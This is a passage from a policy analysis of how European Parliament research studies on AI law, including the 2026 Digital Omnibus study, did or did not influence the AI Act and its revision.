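Graux and colleagues admit that this model is naïve in the short or even medium term. It also fits poorly with their own explanation of why AI might need a specific law, which is that AI systems can act in ways nobody fully anticipates and that several together can create risks none would create alone. They don't explain how general rules for all digital products would deal with these problems.

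### Whether overlap holds companies back

Graux and colleagues can show by legal analysis that two laws require similar work from the same company. They drew on some earlier research, including a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation by the law professor Philipp Hacker, who had already concluded that the AI Act was insufficiently coordinated with other laws, as heise online's *AI regulation* reported. Graux and colleagues make occasional errors. For example, they first say that developers of high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own compliance, except in biometrics, but then list conditions that would rule this out for many of the same systems. Their basic finding that the laws overlap is still solid.

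Graux and colleagues write in their summary that the overlapping requirements often deter companies from adopting AI and delay products, and that small European firms may suffer more than multinationals. But they relied entirely on legal analysis and existing literature, and didn't interview companies or estimate compliance costs.

The figures they do give show that Europe is behind but don't explain why. A 2025 *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI companies contained 42 from the US and three from the EU. Regulation may be one reason, but Eager and colleagues found others in 2020, including a lack of skills, money and willingness to change. Small firms faced mostly the same obstacles to using AI as to using digital technology in general. Some of the 2025 figures also needed more checking. A projection of 378 million AI users worldwide appears just before the incompatible claim that two-thirds of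 the world's population use AI regularly.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from industry. In July 2025, 45 European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone enforcement of the AI Act. A related report claimed that unclear risk categories were making businesses hesitate to adopt AI. Companies know best why they hesitate, but these companies also wanted a delay. Their complaint was about unclear categories and roles within the AI Act, so it would apply even if the Act overlapped with no other law.

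The claim about small firms is plausible, because a company with ten employees can't spread the cost of a lawyer the way a multinational can. But not all of the overlaps affect small firms. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments and most of the Digital Markets Act apply only to the largest platforms, and NIS2 applies mostly to larger organisations. The burden on small firms would come mainly from the GDPR, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and the study has no figures for it.

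Nobody could have measured the full effect in 2025, because most of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. Graux and colleagues acknowledge just before their recommendations that there is no definitive evidence on impacts, and they write that they are not suggesting immediate action. This caveat belongs in the summary, the part MEPs are most likely to read.

ITRE was probably a sympathetic audience. The study quotes a June 2025 committee document that attributes Europe's position in AI to weak investment and too much regulation. The document predates the study by four months, so it shows what some on the committee already believed rather than how they received the findings. *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, an outside legal commentary from MediaLaws, treated the study as an assessment of whether the combined rules produce uncertainty and uneven burdens, and placed it in the wider EU effort to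 streamline digital law.

Critics of simplification mostly objected to the politics around the study, not to the study itself. Graux and colleagues report that 52 civil society organisations and experts opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the AI Act, especially without credible evidence that this was necessary. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission should never have proposed the later amendments, which EDRi believes weaken the Act.

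The European Parliament's 2026 study for IMCO recommends that MEPs distinguish measures that mainly remove duplication from those that change how core safeguards work. On that basis, a joint template for the bank's two assessments should be acceptable to both sides, while abolishing the fundamental rights assessment would need a separate justification.

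## Whether the studies changed the law

MEPs are free to ignore a policy department's advice. It is difficult to find out whether they followed a study's recommendations, because nobody has to reply to them and the trilogues that settle the wording of a law take place in private.

### What would count as influence

Four kinds of evidence could link a study to a law. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest.

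| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The authors present the study in committee | Some MEPs had a chance to hear the findings | Hearing a finding is not the same as accepting it |
| A parliamentary report cites the study | Whoever drafted the report knew that the study existed | Drafters can cite a study without using it |
| An amendment matches a recommendation | The authors and the MEPs wanted the same thing | Others may have asked for it earlier |
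| A negotiator names the study as the reason for a change | The study probably mattered to at least one person in the room | Politicians like to present their own choices as expert advice |

A match between a study and an amendment is more convincing evidence of influence if the study came first and nobody more powerful had already asked for the same change. A lack of evidence doesn't prove much, though, because a study may help an MEP understand a bill and negotiate better without changing their position, and no document would record this.

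### Eleven citations in the AIDA report

The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which AIDA adopted that March, cites eleven studies from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, to which the department belonged. They include the 2020 study by Eager and colleagues, RAND Europe's study of working conditions and the January 2022 overview of gaps in EU digital law. The report also cites fifteen studies that it attributes to EPRS and six of AIDA's own working papers.

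These citations all appear in the long list of "having regard to" clauses at the start of the resolution, along with the EU treaties and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Such a clause doesn't show which finding MEPs used, or for what. The explanatory statement, which sets out the reasoning behind the report, doesn't name any of the studies.

The citations depended little on the argument, as an earlier version shows. The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), dated 2 November 2021, already listed nine of the eleven studies. In its opening paragraphs, the rapporteur, Axel Voss, warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states, and called AI the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. Bertuzzi (2022) reported that progressive groups thought his draft focused too much on international competition.

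These phrases are missing from the final version, which has a calmer introduction with more about fundamental rights. The final version also corrects AI's expected contribution to the world economy from €11 billion to €11 trillion. The lower figure was an obvious slip, since the draft had compared the sum to China's GDP. The nine citations stayed where they were. They are good evidence of what AIDA had on file, but not of what it relied on.

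The full Parliament adopted the resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. But the resolution was not binding, and AIDA had no power to amend the AI Act.

The studies could more plausibly have influenced the law through AIDA's members. Brando Benifei, Dragoş Tudorache and Eva Maydell all voted for the report in committee. Benifei and Tudorache were also Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI Act, and Maydell was responsible for ITRE's opinion on it. Three of the MEPs with the most say over the Act had therefore sat on the committee for which the department had produced a series of AI studies. They may have learned a lot from these studies, but it is also possible that they never read them.

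### The AI Act and the ban on social scoring

IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) were jointly responsible for the AI Act. Their report of 22 May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023) is unlikely to contain many citations because legislative reports consist mainly of amendments. In the rapporteurs' draft, published earlier, the explanatory statement begins on page 159 of 161. It is unclear whether the 2023 report names any of the department's studies.

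The same is true of Parliament's final position on the Act, which the Council of the European Union (2024) reproduced. The position refers to the opinions of five committees, including ITRE but not EMPL, and to the report by IMCO and LIBE. In a legislative resolution, such references mainly record the steps of the procedure, so the absence of a study is not evidence that MEPs ignored it.

The final Act's ban on social scoring would very probably have covered private companies even without the January 2022 study. The Commission had proposed the ban only for public authorities, which the study listed as a gap. But the data protection authorities had already asked for private companies to be included in June 2021, and the Council's presidency had added them to its compromise text that November. The study very probably made no difference on insurance either, because the Council's text had added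 it to the high-risk list before the study appeared. The final Act still leaves out military AI, which the study also listed as a gap.

The study is more likely to have influenced the Act's provisions on remedies. It recommended adding remedies, and Articles 85 and 86 of the final Act let people complain to a market surveillance authority and demand an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. But any lawyer who read the proposal in 2021 could have noticed that it had no remedies for victims, so the match is weak evidence of the study's influence at best.

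### The February 2026 study of the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's revision is a clearer test of the studies' influence, because this time the committee that requested the study was about to amend the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to simplify EU digital law, one on data, privacy and cybersecurity and the other on the AI Act. IMCO, which again shared responsibility for the AI proposal with LIBE, asked for an analysis of both. Goda Skiotytė and Audronė Sadauskaitė of the consultancy Visionary Analytics wrote the study, which the European Parliament published on 24 February 2026.

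Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė analysed the Commission's texts, collected published reactions and interviewed nine experts in January 2026. They name seven of the experts, all with academic titles, and leave two anonymous. The study's 209 footnotes largely cite law firms, industry groups, campaigners and academics who responded to the package in its first weeks, in a few cases on LinkedIn. The study is therefore a useful summary of the debate, but it does not test who was right. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė describe their conclusions as a starting point for discussion, based on preliminary reactions.

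They mainly distinguish between removing duplication and weakening safeguards. They found broad support for a "once-only" assessment, under which a medical device containing AI would go through one procedure for both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Most of those they consulted also welcomed simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, and central supervision of some large AI systems by the AI Office.

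The disputed changes to the AI Act included the new start dates, softer duties on AI literacy, testing outside the laboratory, and wider permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to check systems for bias. The wider permission would help with the conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR that Graux and colleagues had described, but it would also let far more companies handle sensitive data.

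The Commission also wanted to drop a public registration requirement for companies that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules. A company could then decide privately that its system was exempt, as long as it could justify the decision to regulators on request. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė explain this change clearly but leave it off their list of the most discussed amendments. It probably belongs there by their own standard, because public registration is a safeguard that no other law duplicates.

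#### Start dates that depend on "readiness"

The original AI Act fixed the start of its high-risk rules at August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. But the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The Commission therefore proposed that the rules start six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or twelve months after for products. If it never confirmed this, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

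The experts whom Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė interviewed generally accepted that companies needed more time, but objected to tying the date to a future decision by the Commission. Companies can't plan a product launch around such a date, and regulators don't know when to have their inspectors in place. There was also a risk that the standards would still not be ready by the final dates.

The study contains a mistake about the length of the delay. Its text gives 16 or 24 months, but the dates in its timeline give at most 12 months for products.

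#### From a duty to an encouragement

The AI Act also required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI systems understand them well enough, including their limits and when a human needs to step in. The Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that it and the member states encourage such knowledge. Critics told Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, or had already written, that workers would lose their legal basis for demanding training. Governments that had resisted compulsory training might also do little.

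The argument for the change was that nobody knew what a "sufficient" level of AI literacy meant. That complaint is fair, but it is a reason to define the term. Companies would still need trained staff to meet other obligations, such as managing risks, so the savings might be small.

#### Five recommendations

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė recommended that Parliament:

1. demand better justification and evidence for each major amendment, including who would benefit and how much different types of companies would save;
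2. put legal certainty first, using guidance, standards and templates where possible and reopening laws only where necessary;
3. look further into whether authorities have the capacity to carry out the changes;
4. add enforceable safeguards, or protect existing ones by rejecting some of the amendments;
5. consider the wider strategic and geopolitical context.

The first recommendation responds to a real weakness, since the Commission estimated that the whole package would save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs but had not carried out a full impact assessment. The other four are very general. None of the five contains wording that an MEP could propose as an amendment, and almost any outcome could count as having considered the geopolitical context. It is therefore hard to tell whether Parliament followed them.

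### From the study to the revised AI Act

Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI proposal on 26 March 2026, thirty days after the study came out. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The IMCO and LIBE committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light from European Parliament’s competent committees* (2026). The full Parliament adopted the text on 16 June.

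The start dates are the closest match with the study. In March, Parliament rejected the readiness trigger and chose fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The December date is in the revised Act, as Orrick's summary confirms. Fixed dates solve the planning problem that Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė had described. But Parliament took these dates from the Commission's proposal, where they were the latest possible start dates, and removed the possibility of an earlier start. Companies therefore got both certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed. Others, including some of the people the study cites, had also criticised the trigger before the study appeared.

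The same problem would affect any match on AI literacy. Critics had published their objections by early December 2025, and Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė cite them. Even if negotiators had restored the original duty word for word, this would not have suggested that the study influenced them. A study that mainly collects other people's reactions can rarely pass the matching test, because someone else has nearly always made the point first.

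The study and the law are again close on the two impact assessments that the bank in the earlier example has to write. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė suggested joint templates, an idea they credit to Graux and colleagues. The revised Act keeps both assessments but allows cross-references. The credit to Graux and colleagues is unusually clear evidence that someone used a policy department study, though the people who used it wrote another one.

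Their request for better evidence had little chance of success because a full impact assessment would probably have taken too long. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* pointed out that the amendments could postpone the high-risk rules only if the EU adopted them before 2 August 2026. That deadline also explains the speed of the negotiations better than the influence of any study does.

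Unlike the Commission's AI proposal, the final law amends the EU's regulation on machinery, a subject that none of the five recommendations mentions.

The formal record does not mention the study. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's resolution of 16 June, cites the report by IMCO and LIBE and opinions from the European Central Bank, two EU advisory bodies and three parliamentary committees, but no studies. Neither ITRE nor EMPL is among the three committees, so the committee that had asked Graux and colleagues about the AI Act's overlaps did not use a formal opinion to press their findings.

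The other half of the package, on data rules, was moving more slowly. MEPs presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026, and negotiations on amendments were to follow after the summer, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė considered the changes to the GDPR the most far-reaching in the package, and MEPs had months rather than weeks to use their analysis of these changes.

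### Two readings of the record

On one reading, in line with De Feo and Jacobs and with Runfeldt, the studies help MEPs who lack the Commission's staff. The IMCO study fits this reading quite well because it explains in plain terms what each amendment would do and lists the Commission's planned guidelines, with the reason each matters to legislators. An MEP with a few assistants would have struggled to compile this between November and March.

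Alternatively, committees may commission and cite studies that suit them. ITRE asked how overlapping laws impede industry, not whether they do, and the groups in EMPL backed a framework for algorithmic management before EPRS finished its study on it. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that MEPs in LIBE were already questioning the Omnibus's aims and the influence of US technology companies on 26 January. Heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports talk in the committee of a "deregulation initiative".

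When the study came out a few weeks later, critics could use it to support their charge of deregulation. Agence Europe, for example, ran the headline *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation” of digital simplification*. But Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė had reported that the charge was contested and that parts of the package had broad support.

Neither reading fits all the evidence. IMCO requested a study whose title refers to identifying overlaps "to Streamline Tech Rules", but its authors were sceptical of much of the streamlining, so they did not simply supply what the title suggested. AIDA's list of citations is too long and too mixed to be a careful selection of supportive evidence. It omits Sartor's study on consumer protection and includes the one by Eager and colleagues on economic opportunities, but this may well be an accident, since AIDA cited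 so many other works on rights.

The sceptical reading better explains how the studies were used in public, while the more generous one depends on private use, for which there is hardly any evidence. Scholarship on Parliament doesn't fill this gap. Runfeldt (2013) and De Feo and Jacobs (2022) wrote before the AI Act became law in 2024, and they mainly describe who supplies Parliament's expertise, not what happens to a particular study afterwards. Finding that out would require asking the rapporteurs' assistants and the political groups' advisers what they consulted when they drafted the amendments.
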